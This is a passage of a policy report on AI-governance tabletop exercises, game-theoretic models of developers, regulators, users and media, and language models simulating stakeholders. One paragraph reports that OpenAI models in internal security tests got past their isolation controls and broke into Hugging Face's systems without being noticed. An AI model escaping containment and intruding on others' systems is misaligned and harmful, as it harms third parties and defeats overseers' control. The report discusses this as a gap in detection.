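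The recommendations probably differ largely because the exercises asked different questions. RAND asked the committees what the president should do and recorded the capabilities that the government lacked. Cibralic and colleagues set out to study how business and civil society could help, so it was to be expected that they would find ways. The participants in Robot Insurgency repeatedly raised their need for companies, and might have had many ideas about what companies could do if the facilitator had asked. The framework also draws on interviews and literature, so it is weak evidence that playing the roles produces ideas that an interview would not.

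These exercises provide the least evidence about the players, but other research gives good reason to think that roles can change decisions a great deal. In the Panalba experiments, groups playing the company's board were far more willing to fight a ban than people asked as individuals.

RAND could separate the three explanations fairly easily. It could give both FlowGPT and an economic crisis to two kinds of group, one playing a cabinet and the other playing a developer, an insurer, a union and a charity. Every group would answer the same question about what the government, companies and civil society should each do that week. Ten runs of each combination would take 40 runs, fewer than the 52 RAND managed in about a year. If the cabinets and the other groups gave much the same answers, the facilitator's question would matter more than who was in the room.

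### What a joint run would add

Such an experiment would still keep officials and everyone else in separate exercises. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends regular tabletop exercises for government, companies and nonprofits together, so that the people who would respond to an AI incident are better connected.

Participants from the three sectors need to play separate actors with their own goals, rather than one committee with a common goal. In a joint run of the FlowGPT scenario, the developer would sit at its own table, with test results that the ministers had not seen. A third table might seat a hospital workers' union, a consumer group and a newspaper. The developer would decide what to disclose, the ministers would decide whether to threaten its funding, and the union would decide whether its members should keep using the affected systems.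 In the second turn, the open-weight model would appear as before, but the ministers might now need help from a developer they had publicly blamed an hour earlier.

This would test some of the officials' assumptions, especially that public money gives a government leverage over a developer. But it would lose some of what makes the format useful. Most of Green's groups spent more than half an hour on a single pay dispute, so two hours would be tight for three tables and two turns, and a larger exercise is harder to repeat. The choice of players would also matter more. If another official played the developer, the ministers would be bargaining with a colleague's guess about how companies behave, so someone who works for one should play that role.

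## Exercises in which agencies and companies play themselves

In some exercises, company staff and government officials already represent their own organisations. A security chief says what her own team would do, and an FBI official answers for the FBI, whereas the officials in RAND's sessions played cabinet members. Most exercises in which people represent their own organisations are rehearsals. Their organisers care more about giving participants the right contacts and a working procedure than about exploring the future.

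### Four hours in Reston

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American power grids, hospitals and other essential services from hackers. In June 2024 it held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA named 13 companies that took part, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and several smaller firms that sell security for AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Departments of Defense and Justice, and officials from other governments also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

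The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies, other agencies and foreign governments, ran an exercise in which participants faced a simulated attack on a system that used AI. They worked through what they would tell each other and how they would respond together. CISA did not reveal the scenario at the time, which is normal for such exercises, but later posted it.

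Clayton Romans, a JCDC official, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. This aim was modest but useful, since a bank whose AI system starts leaking customer data may not know whether to call the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it or the FBI. Role-players could not have achieved this, because the contacts had to be people who actually held the relevant jobs.

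It is hard to say what else the exercise achieved. CISA's announcement the next day included statements from ten of the companies. All ten praised the exercise or its aims, and none mentioned a fault it had exposed. Companies are unlikely to admit faults in a press release. But CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* doesn't list any either, although one objective was to find weaknesses in the response plans of companies and the government.

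CISA then drafted a playbook for handling AI incidents and tested it in a second exercise. This time the participants included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems. Testing a draft before publishing it is a sensible use of an exercise, and the operators were a good addition because they may be the first to notice a problem.

### One participant's doubts

Lucas, a participant, writes in *Thoughts* that CISA ran the exercise very well and should hold more of them, but that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to work on. Companies may already have ways to share information and choose not to use them because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. Lucas would rather ask what each organisation needs to know, who could tell it, and what stops them.

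The answers differ because a large group may contain a company's customers, competitors and suppliers. For example, Amazon and Microsoft both buy chips from Nvidia and compete with each other in cloud computing. If one of them found a flaw in a chip, it would want to tell Nvidia immediately, but it might not want its rival to learn which of its services were exposed. A company might also tell the Defense Department something that it would hesitate to tell the Justice Department, which can prosecute it. Lucas therefore wanted much more specific rules about who receives what information and which details the sender removes first.

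Lucas also doubted that AI incidents need separate arrangements, since fields such as healthcare and finance already have procedures they could adapt. Other participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Organisers could help settle this disagreement by running an exercise in which one group uses the existing procedures and another uses a new playbook, then comparing how the groups cope.

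### The playbook and what became of it

In the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, CISA asks organisations that develop, supply or use AI to report attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and gives them a checklist of what to include. CISA is to analyse the reports and warn others who may be at risk. All of this is voluntary. In CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, a former Homeland Security and Cyber Command official argued that the playbook's success would depend on trust.

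Since then, CISA has lost many of the people who maintained that trust. In July 2025, the JCDC lost more than 100 contractors when a contract with the technology firm ICF expired, leaving about ten, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The JCDC has only a small federal staff, so contractors had arranged its meetings, written its memos and helped it keep in touch with other agencies. If an exercise mainly helps people learn whom to call, much of that benefit is lost when those people leave.

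Companies' legal protection has become less certain too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that when the law lapsed in September 2025, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not say whether they would. Congress has since revived the law for limited periods. It is now due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). This is the kind of obstacle Lucas described, because a company's lawyers may tell it to wait even when it knows whom to call.

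Meanwhile, the government has been setting up other channels. The White House ordered an information-sharing centre for AI security in 2025, but in February 2026 a CISA official described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). In July 2026, CISA created a framework called ANCHOR-CI for working with companies that run critical infrastructure (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2026). Two weeks later, the White House said the US was launching a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

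President Trump's AI task force has since taken up a problem close to the one the playbook was written for. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. But the White House has left CISA out of public discussions of the task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Companies now have more places to report an AI incident and are less sure which one to use.

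A real incident in July 2026 exposed a different gap, in detection. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice until after somebody had notified the FBI. OpenAI and the FBI had both attended the Reston exercise two years earlier. It is unclear whether anyone used the playbook, but no reporting procedure could have helped OpenAI before it noticed the break-in.

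Lucas argued that discussions of security focus too much on prevention, and that the real gains come from detecting attacks sooner. A tabletop exercise can easily fail to test detection, because the facilitator usually starts by telling everyone that something has happened. An organiser could instead give one participant an ambiguous first sign, such as an odd bill for computing time, and see how long it takes the others to hear about it.

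### The US Army and its suppliers

In April 2026, the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise with senior executives from a dozen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, and from two more that asked the Army not to name them. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, designed and ran the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific with continuous cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, participants discussed how AI agents could help fend off the attacks, how to lure and manipulate an enemy's agents, and which defensive tasks might eventually run without people.

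An exercise like this can have quick results. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, discussed the exercise with reporters two days later. His command planned to test new AI tools, possibly in cycles of 30 to 90 days, before formally buying them. Role-players who came up with the same plan would still have had to persuade an official like Eubank to adopt it.

However, the Army wanted advice on where to invest in automated defences, and many of the companies in the room sell them. Eubank said the Army would fall further behind if AI only assisted people. That may well be true, but these executives' agreement would be weak evidence for it. The Army could have balanced them with independent researchers, or with soldiers who had used the companies' earlier products.

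Disputes between real organizations can also affect who takes part in an exercise. Anthropic was not among the named companies, although its Mythos Preview model was one reason officials in Washington were worried about AI-driven attacks that month. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which may explain its absence, but it may also have stayed away for another reason or been one of the two unnamed companies. In a role-play, another participant could have represented Anthropic.

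### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

The Canadian exercise, a day-long workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, was less of a rehearsal. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance and considered five scenarios for 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes these scenarios.

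The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the mildest scenario, progress stalls. In the next, AI falls short of AGI but leaves society vulnerable to misuse and to a gradual loss of human decision-making. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In one, rivals each control a superintelligence; in another, a single actor controls the only one; and in the third, nobody can control the AI.

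The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is unsurprising, since the organisers had chosen the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, and three of the five included superintelligence. The exercise is better evidence that a government was willing to spend a day considering these possibilities than that the possibilities are likely.

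It is also hard to tell what the officials thought. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew on background literature as well as the discussion, and note that participants did not necessarily agree with everything in the text. One recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Support from Canadian intelligence officials would be important news, but readers cannot find out whether they agreed. But without the rule, the officials might not have spoken freely or come at all.

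Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend asking citizens and civil society how much risk they would accept. Researchers and CIGI itself seem to have been the only civil society participants in the workshop. They could probably have said more about what AI might do than about which risks a union's members or a charity's clients would accept.

### Companies rehearse a revolt

Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which broke the story in Axios in October. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them, and said the company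 does not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Most of the planning that Curi describes is about Congress, though the headline is about a public revolt. Company planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down and would run into difficulties, such as a fragile economy that depends on building data centres and open-weight models already in circulation. The companies know that regulation cannot pass now, so they are trying to educate members of Congress and influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

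Curi's account describes the public mainly in terms of its mood, much as Intelligence Rising does. In it, people are already wary of AI, and a disaster would make them angrier, which would put pressure on politicians. The account does not mention anyone playing a customer, a protester or a union, but Curi relies largely on unnamed insiders, who may have left out some roles.

Part of the public revolt that OpenAI is wargaming may happen without a disaster. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll from late September in which 63% of US adults supported an immediate pause in AI development. A company can learn from such a poll how many people are unhappy, but not what they would do after a blackout or what would satisfy them. They might want compensation, a permanent shutdown or the chief executive's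 resignation, and a briefing for Congress would provide none of these.

The companies could learn more by inviting a consumer group or a union to play itself, but a hostile guest could publish the list of disasters the company is preparing for. A reasonable compromise would be to invite former union negotiators or consumer advocates who sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Office-holders and role-players

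People who play themselves know details that role-players have to invent. A company's head of security knows who can take a model offline at night and which contracts require the company to warn customers first. These participants can also fix the problems they find, such as two agencies having no way to reach each other, while a student in the same role could only report them.

But office-holders have more to lose by being honest. If an executive in Reston had admitted that her company would spend a week with its lawyers before disclosing a breach, she would have told the Justice Department, her customers and her competitors all at once. The Chatham House Rule would not have helped, because the people she most needed to hide it from were in the room. Two companies did not want the Army to say that they had attended.

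These exercises probably make companies look more cooperative than they would be in a crisis. In Intelligence Rising, company players hid research from the government. An OpenAI executive is unlikely to do that in front of US Cyber Command, even if the company might consider it in reality.

Green's experiments don't show whether office-holders or role-players are more accurate, because even the professional negotiators among his role-players were not representing their own employers in front of competitors and regulators. The choice should therefore depend on the purpose of the exercise. Office-holders are clearly better for testing a contact list, and role-players are probably better for finding out how a company might evade a rule.

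Organisers could ask participants to write down privately what their organisation would really do, and the facilitator could read out the answers without names. This needs several companies of each kind, because everyone could identify the answer from the only chip maker in the room. Participants could also swap roles for an hour. For example, a CISA official playing OpenAI could delay a report for a week, and OpenAI's staff could then discuss the consequences without having suggested the delay themselves.

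Keeping some results secret is reasonable because a list of unrepaired faults would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether an exercise was useful. CISA could publish how many faults each exercise exposed and how many the participants had fixed a year later, without describing any of them.

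## A game-theoretic model of developers, regulators, users and the media

Anyone can rerun a mathematical model, unlike the exercise in Reston. A research group around The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, has built several such models of AI governance. The models use evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread in a population when people copy those who are doing better. The group's 2025 model has four kinds of actor: developers, regulators, users and the media. The media make their own choices in this model, whereas the press and the public were part of the background in Intelligence Rising and RAND's cabinet exercises.

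### Regulators with no reason to regulate

The group began by modelling encounters between one user, one developer and one regulator in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024). The user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI product, and the developer decides whether to pay to make it safe. The regulator decides whether to pay for checks that catch unsafe developers, which it then fines. All three can gain from adoption: the user gets a useful product, the developer makes a sale, and the regulator receives funding, for example from a tax on AI sales.

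The regulator receives this funding whether or not it does its job. Enforcement costs it money, and punishing a developer costs it more, so it always earns more by doing neither. Raising the fine does not help, because nobody imposes it. Developers therefore build unsafe products. Users adopt them if unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, and otherwise avoid AI altogether.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government rewarded regulators for catching unsafe developers. These rewards could produce an endless cycle when unsafe AI still had some value for users. Regulators enforced the rules while there were offenders to catch, so developers became safe to avoid fines. With nobody left to catch, regulators stopped paying for enforcement, and unsafe products returned.

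The second remedy relies on users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding, so enforcement is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the funding. In the model, the funding was 4 arbitrary units. Trust, safety and enforcement could last when enforcement cost 0.5, but not when it cost 5. At the higher cost, adoption fell even where unsafe AI was slightly useful, because users turned down products that would have benefited them.

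This remedy works only if users know which regulators are doing their job. Alalawi and colleagues suggested adding academics and commentators, who could tell users this. But commentators need a reason to put in the effort of finding out.

### Four actors with two options each

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) added this fourth population, which they call the commentariat and which includes opinion leaders as well as the media. They asked when the media would investigate, whether investigations would make AI safer, and whether the media should watch developers or regulators. A Royal Society journal published the paper online in April 2026.

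| Actor | Two options | What the actor can gain | What the actor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Investigate, or recommend without investigating | b_I for a correct recommendation | c_I for investigating, c_w for a wrong recommendation |
| User | Follow the recommendation, or never adopt AI | b_U from a safe product, ε × b_U from an unsafe one | The same ε × b_U, if ε is negative |
| Developer | Build a safe product or an unsafe one | b_P if the user adopts it | c_P for safety, or a fine u |
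| Regulator | Regulate effectively or not | b_R if the user adopts, b_fo for catching an unsafe developer | c_R for effective regulation, v for each punishment |

The number ε measures how useful an unsafe product is compared with a safe one. It is negative if unsafe AI leaves users worse off than they would be without AI.

Media that investigate are always right, while those that don't are wrong with probability p. (The paper's text at one point describes p as the chance of being right, but its payoff tables use it as the chance of being wrong.) A mistake may lead the user to reject a safe product or adopt an unsafe one. A developer earns nothing if the user rejects its product, and if the product was safe, the developer has still paid for the safety work.

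### How strategies spread

Actors in the model change strategy by copying each other, not by working out the best one. The computer picks two members of the same population, say two developers, and compares their average earnings. Developer A then copies developer B's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's earnings − A's earnings))), a formula known as the Fermi rule. The number β sets how strongly actors respond to differences in earnings.

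Suppose an unsafe developer earning 0 compares itself with a safe one earning 2. With β = 1, it copies the safe developer 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value Balabanova and colleagues used, it copies only 55% of the time, so a worse strategy can survive for a while by chance. Actors also occasionally switch strategies at random, which brings back strategies that had died out. The researchers then calculate what share of the time the populations spend in each combination of strategies.

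They also analysed a version with infinitely many actors, in which chance has no effect and a strategy's share grows whenever it earns more than the alternative. There, a state where every member of a population behaves the same way is stable if anyone who switched alone would earn less.

### When investigating pays and when safety pays

Two conditions follow directly from the payoffs. Suppose that the media watch developers and every user follows their recommendations. An outlet that investigates earns b_I − c_I. One that doesn't is right with probability 1 − p and wrong with probability p, so on average it earns (1 − p) × b_I − p × c_w. Investigating is better when

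c_I < p × (b_I + c_w).

By investigating, the outlet avoids mistakes that would embarrass it and lose it the praise for being right. If the payoff is 3 for being right and −1 for being wrong, and p is 0.3, the outlet will investigate at any cost below 1.2. If only half of users follow recommendations, the limit falls to 0.6, because the outlet's reputation is at stake half as often.

The second condition concerns developers who face uninformed media and no effective regulator. A safe developer makes a sale unless the media wrongly warn the user off, and earns (1 − p) × b_P − c_P on average. An unsafe developer makes a sale only when the media wrongly recommend its product, and earns p × b_P. Safety is therefore the better choice when

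(1 − 2p) × b_P > c_P.

If p is 0.5, the left side is zero and developers never do better by making safe products, since safe and unsafe products are equally likely to be recommended.

Take a benefit of 4 from adoption, a safety cost of 2 and p = 0.3.

| Media | Regulator | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not investigate | Not effective | 0.7 × 4 − 2 = 0.8 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
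| Investigate | Effective or not | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 |
| Do not investigate | Effective, with a fine of u | 0.7 × 4 − 2 = 0.8 | 0.3 × (4 − u) |

In the first row, unsafe developers earn 0.4 more than safe ones, so unsafe development spreads. In the last row, a fine above about 1.33 makes safe development earn more. The fine has to be more than three times the 0.4 gap because an unsafe developer pays it only when a user adopts the product, which happens 30% of the time.

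If only a share x of outlets investigates, p in the second condition becomes p × (1 − x), the chance that a random outlet is wrong. In this example, safe development gives developers the higher payoff once about one outlet in six investigates. Developers also earn more when all outlets investigate (2) than when none do (1.2), because careful developers no longer lose sales to mistaken warnings.

### Should the media watch developers or regulators?

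Balabanova and colleagues first modelled the media as investigators that always reported honestly. When the media investigated developers, users learned to trust media recommendations, developers built safe products and regulators did nothing. When the media investigated regulators instead, all three groups cooperated under a wide range of conditions, except when regulation was very expensive and even unsafe AI was slightly useful.

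The researchers then let the media choose. When outlets had little to gain from being right and little to lose from being wrong, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. The main simulations used an investigation cost of 5 and p = 0.5, so the first condition required the gain and the loss together to exceed 10, a high threshold in a model where a developer earns 4 from adoption. Modelling the media as a separate player clearly mattered here, because the collapse could not have happened if the model had assumed they were honest.

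The stable states suggest that, in theory, having the media watch developers is simpler than having them watch regulators. If the media watch developers, investigations, user trust and safe products can coexist stably as long as investigating pays and safety costs less than a sale brings in. Effective regulation is never part of that state, because the regulator would be paying to catch nobody. If the media watch regulators, all four actors can cooperate stably, but this also requires that the fine exceed the cost of safety and that effective regulation cost less than the funding that comes with adoption.

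This comparison assumes that investigating a developer costs the same as investigating a regulator, which is doubtful. A journalist can often learn from public records or former staff whether an agency has inspected anything, but it is harder to judge whether a new model is safe when the developer holds the test results. If checking a developer cost 2 and checking a regulator cost 1, an outlet with the limit of 1.2 calculated above would check only regulators.

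The finding that investigative media make regulators unnecessary depends even more on the assumptions. In the model, investigators never make mistakes, everyone who might adopt the product either follows their advice or avoids AI, and an unsafe product harms only its adopters, so a regulator has no harm to prevent. But criminals could use an unsafe AI product to attack a hospital, and a bad review would not protect the patients.

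A good outcome can also be stable but hard to reach. If unsafe AI harms its users, a world where nobody investigates, trusts AI, builds it safely or regulates it is stable too, whichever actor the media watch. The first outlet to investigate would lose money because no users would be listening to it.

Finally, Balabanova and colleagues keep p constant. A real outlet could save money by recommending every product, and it would be wrong only as often as products were unsafe. Once all developers were safe, it would never be wrong, so other outlets would have no reason to pay for investigations, and unsafe developers could return.

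### Media without a government

A later model does produce a cycle of this kind. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) removed the regulator to see what the media could achieve alone. They use "soft regulation" to mean that developers build safe products to protect their reputation, without any legal penalty. Users have four options: adopt everything, adopt nothing, pay to follow good media, or follow free media whose advice is random.

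The researchers cite real cases in which publicity changed a company's behaviour. In May 2024, a viral post showed that Google's AI search feature had recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, and Google adjusted the feature. Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit contracts stopped employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses. But publicity may not have worked in the way the model describes. Developers in the model respond because users stop adopting their products, whereas few people would have given up ChatGPT over an employment contract. OpenAI may have worried more about how its staff or politicians would react.

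If all users followed good media that were right with probability q, developers would do better by choosing safety when (2q − 1) times their benefit exceeded the cost of safety. This is the earlier condition with q in place of 1 − p. For q = 0.9 and a benefit of 0.4, the cost of safety must be below 0.32. In the simulations, cooperation broke down at a safety cost of about 0.25, presumably because some users adopted everything or listened to bad media. It also broke down when the cost to users of following good media rose above about 0.35. The higher either cost was, the more accurate the media had to be to sustain cooperation.

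Even within these limits, cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. Good media led developers to act safely, and users then noticed that people who adopted everything did just as well without paying for advice. As more users stopped paying, unsafe developers spread by exploiting them, which made good media worth paying for again. In the four-actor model, users can't adopt AI without following a recommendation, and the recommendation is free. Adding that option and charging for good information was enough to replace a stable state with a cycle.

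The outcome also depended on the starting mix of strategies. With one set of costs, the cycle persisted if half of the developers were safe at the start, but adoption and safe development both disappeared if only 45% were. Of 1,172,286 starting mixes, 38.6% ended in this collapse. This percentage is not the probability of collapse, because there is no reason to think that every mix is equally likely. In a version with a limited number of actors who sometimes switched strategies at random, populations that started in the collapsed state escaped it.

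*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at users and treats trust as checking less often. One type of user checks a developer every time until several results in a row are safe, then checks only occasionally, and returns to checking every time if a check finds something unsafe. Safe and widely adopted AI emerged when the penalty for unsafe products exceeded the extra cost of safety and checking was not too costly for users to do at least sometimes. The model fixes both the penalty and the cost of checking, so it cannot show whether a regulator would impose the penalty or whether journalists would reduce the cost of checking.

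### GPT-4o and Mistral Large in the four roles

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play their game. In some runs all four actors were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in others they were copies of Mistral Large. Each copy received a short description of the situation, its role and the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and had to answer only "Option A" or "Option B". Each game lasted one round, and the actors could not communicate.

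When the media watched developers, the results were close to the theory's predictions. The media investigated if the reputational benefit was high enough, developers were mostly safe, and regulators did not regulate effectively. When the media watched regulators, the regulators still mostly failed to regulate effectively, which the theory had not predicted. Media agents using GPT-4o investigated more often than those using Mistral, while regulator agents using Mistral regulated effectively slightly more often than those using GPT-4o.

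The example prompt in the paper makes these results hard to interpret. It describes the lax regulator before the strict one, the fast developer before the cautious one, and rejecting AI before adopting it. The payoffs show that Option A is the second choice in each pair, but the prompt doesn't define the letters. A language model that matched the first description to the first letter could have picked Option B as the strict choice, and the researchers would have recorded a lax regulator. Using letters was a reasonable way to stop words such as "trust" from influencing the answers, but the order of the descriptions may also have influenced them.

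The regulators' agreement with theory is also less impressive than it looks. In the example prompt, a regulator earns more from Option B whatever the others do, so a language model only has to compare numbers to choose that option.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, had the same two language models play the three-actor game. They produced less trust and more unsafe development than the theory predicts, though the results were more optimistic with GPT-4o than with Mistral Large. In single-round games, making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation encouraged trust, effective regulation and safe products with GPT-4o, but led to low trust with Mistral Large. A policymaker could therefore get opposite advice depending on which model they used. Newer language models differ at least as much. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam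 and colleagues, 2026) tested seven in a race between two companies. In the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe development ranged from 17% to 83% across the models, compared with 56% for people.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

None of the payoffs in the four-actor model come from data. The model gives an exact formula for when a media outlet investigates, but using it would require an estimate of what a newspaper loses by recommending a dangerous AI product. The directions of the effects are therefore more useful than the thresholds. For example, it's fairly safe to conclude that cheaper investigations make accurate reporting more likely, though most people would expect this without the model.

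The group has tested a related model on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired about 340 participants as developers racing each other. Unsafe development was faster and earned more each round, but it raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often. According to Pham and colleagues, unsafe choices in the evolutionary model's main setting fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to about 2% at 90%. To match the participants' behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower β from 2 to 0.01 and allow more random switching.

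The participants responded more to each other. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. If the patterns hold up, the four-actor model has a gap, because its developers copy each other but never race, so none can fall behind.

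The four-actor model also leaves out competition between states, so a regulator never has to worry that strict rules will help a rival country. In Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise, by contrast, rivalry between the United States and China shaped almost everything. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may move to countries with looser rules and that regulators may copy rival blocs, and they suggest modelling each bloc as an island loosely connected to the others.

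The model leaves out lobbying and bribery. In the worked example, a safe developer facing investigative media earns 2. If it could buy a favourable media recommendation for an unsafe product, it would earn 4 minus the price, so without an effective regulator it would gain by paying any price below 2. The payment could be advertising or early access to new models. A developer might similarly pay a regulator to ignore unsafe products. The regulator's funding already depends on adoption, which gives it some interest in the industry's success, but developers in the model cannot exploit this.

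Two options per actor also leave out much of what happens in practice. Anthropic's six-week delay and Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon, for example, don't fit neatly into "safe" or "unsafe". In the model, the media can inform users but can't campaign for a law, no actor can strike or sue, and scandals have no lasting effects. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists how public scandals change developers' incentives as a question for future research.

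Users, and perhaps small software companies, can reasonably be modelled as large populations whose members copy one another. This assumption fits frontier developers and national regulators less well. The simulations have 100 of each, but a country may have only one AI regulator, with no domestic peers to copy. The assumption would be more realistic if governments left enforcement to competing private auditors, an arrangement Alalawi and colleagues also have in mind.

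Agreement among these models is weak evidence for their conclusions, because Han is an author of all of them and they share most of their assumptions.

### What a game with people cannot do

If each of the 1,172,286 starting mixes had been a three-hour exercise, playing them one after another would have taken about 400 years. With a model, researchers can also change one number while holding everything else constant, which was not the case in the two AI 2027 games. They can also follow a cycle through many generations of strategies, while most exercises with people end after a few turns.

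Readers can also find the assumption behind a result and replace it. For example, someone might object that a regulator could fine an unsafe developer before any user adopts the product. In the worked example with uninformed media, the unsafe developer would then earn 1.2 − u instead of 0.3 × (4 − u), and the fine needed to make safety more profitable would drop from about 1.33 to 0.4, so early inspections would allow much smaller fines. A player in a tabletop exercise could raise the same objection, but the facilitator would have to guess how much difference it made.

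The player might, however, do something the modeller had not thought of. None of these models accounts for a player misreading a document, for example by signing the Singapore Agreement without noticing that it contains no promise not to hack.

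## Language models playing the stakeholders

A language model playing a stakeholder can make moves that a game theorist never wrote into the equations, and a program can prompt it for thousands of them. It is hard to know whether real organisations would behave the same way, and researchers often don't check. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fifteen of them relied only on whether the behaviour seemed plausible, which is weak evidence because language models are so good at producing convincing text.

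Le and colleagues built PolicyCast to check simulated stakeholders against records of real AI policies. It is useful for testing the effect of separate players, because the same models make the same predictions with and without them.

### Three predictions about a policy

PolicyCast contains 1,260 AI policies, including bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies, and 711 analyses of them by law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. A language model reads a short summary of a policy and predicts whether it will pass, which stakeholders it will materially affect, and whether it will benefit or harm each of them. Le and colleagues aim to give the model only evidence from before the decision and to score its predictions against later evidence.

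The stakeholders are described at three levels. The most specific level consists of named organisations, such as NVIDIA, but most of these appear in too few policies for a model to learn much about them. The middle level has 34 roles, such as "chipmakers" and "frontier AI labs", and the broadest has 12 categories, such as "compute supply".

The score for predictions of benefit and harm is macro-F1, which stops a model from doing well by always giving the more common answer. Suppose 64 of 100 stakeholders benefit from the policies that affect them and 36 are harmed. A model that always predicts "benefit" is right 64% of the time but never identifies a harmed stakeholder. F1 scores each answer separately from 0 to 1, using the formula 2PR / (P + R). For "harm", P is the share of a model's harm predictions that are correct, and R is the share of harmed stakeholders it identifies. This model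 gets 0.78 for "benefit" and 0 for "harm", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.39.

Predicting whether a bill would pass proved a poor test of political insight. Very few American AI bills pass (14 of the 558 that Le and colleagues identified in Congress since 2015), so a rule based only on whether a bill is before the US Congress does well. On 99 bills with known outcomes, this rule scored 0.86, where guessing would score 0.50. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80, or 0.89 when it was also given earlier events.

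Eight agents that discussed each bill for three rounds before a final summary did best, at 0.96. This would be the strongest result in favour of multi-actor simulation, but 64% of the bills were decided before the models finished training, so the training data may have included their outcomes.

### One analyst or 34 actors

The main comparison covers the 34 roles and 153 policies from 2024 onwards. In the joint version, a model gets a single prompt about all the actors. In the independent version, a separate copy of the model plays each actor without seeing the others' answers. In the collaborative version, the copies read one another's first answers and may revise their own once. The table shows the macro-F1 scores for predicting benefit or harm.

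| Model | One joint prompt | Independent agents | Agents who revise once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

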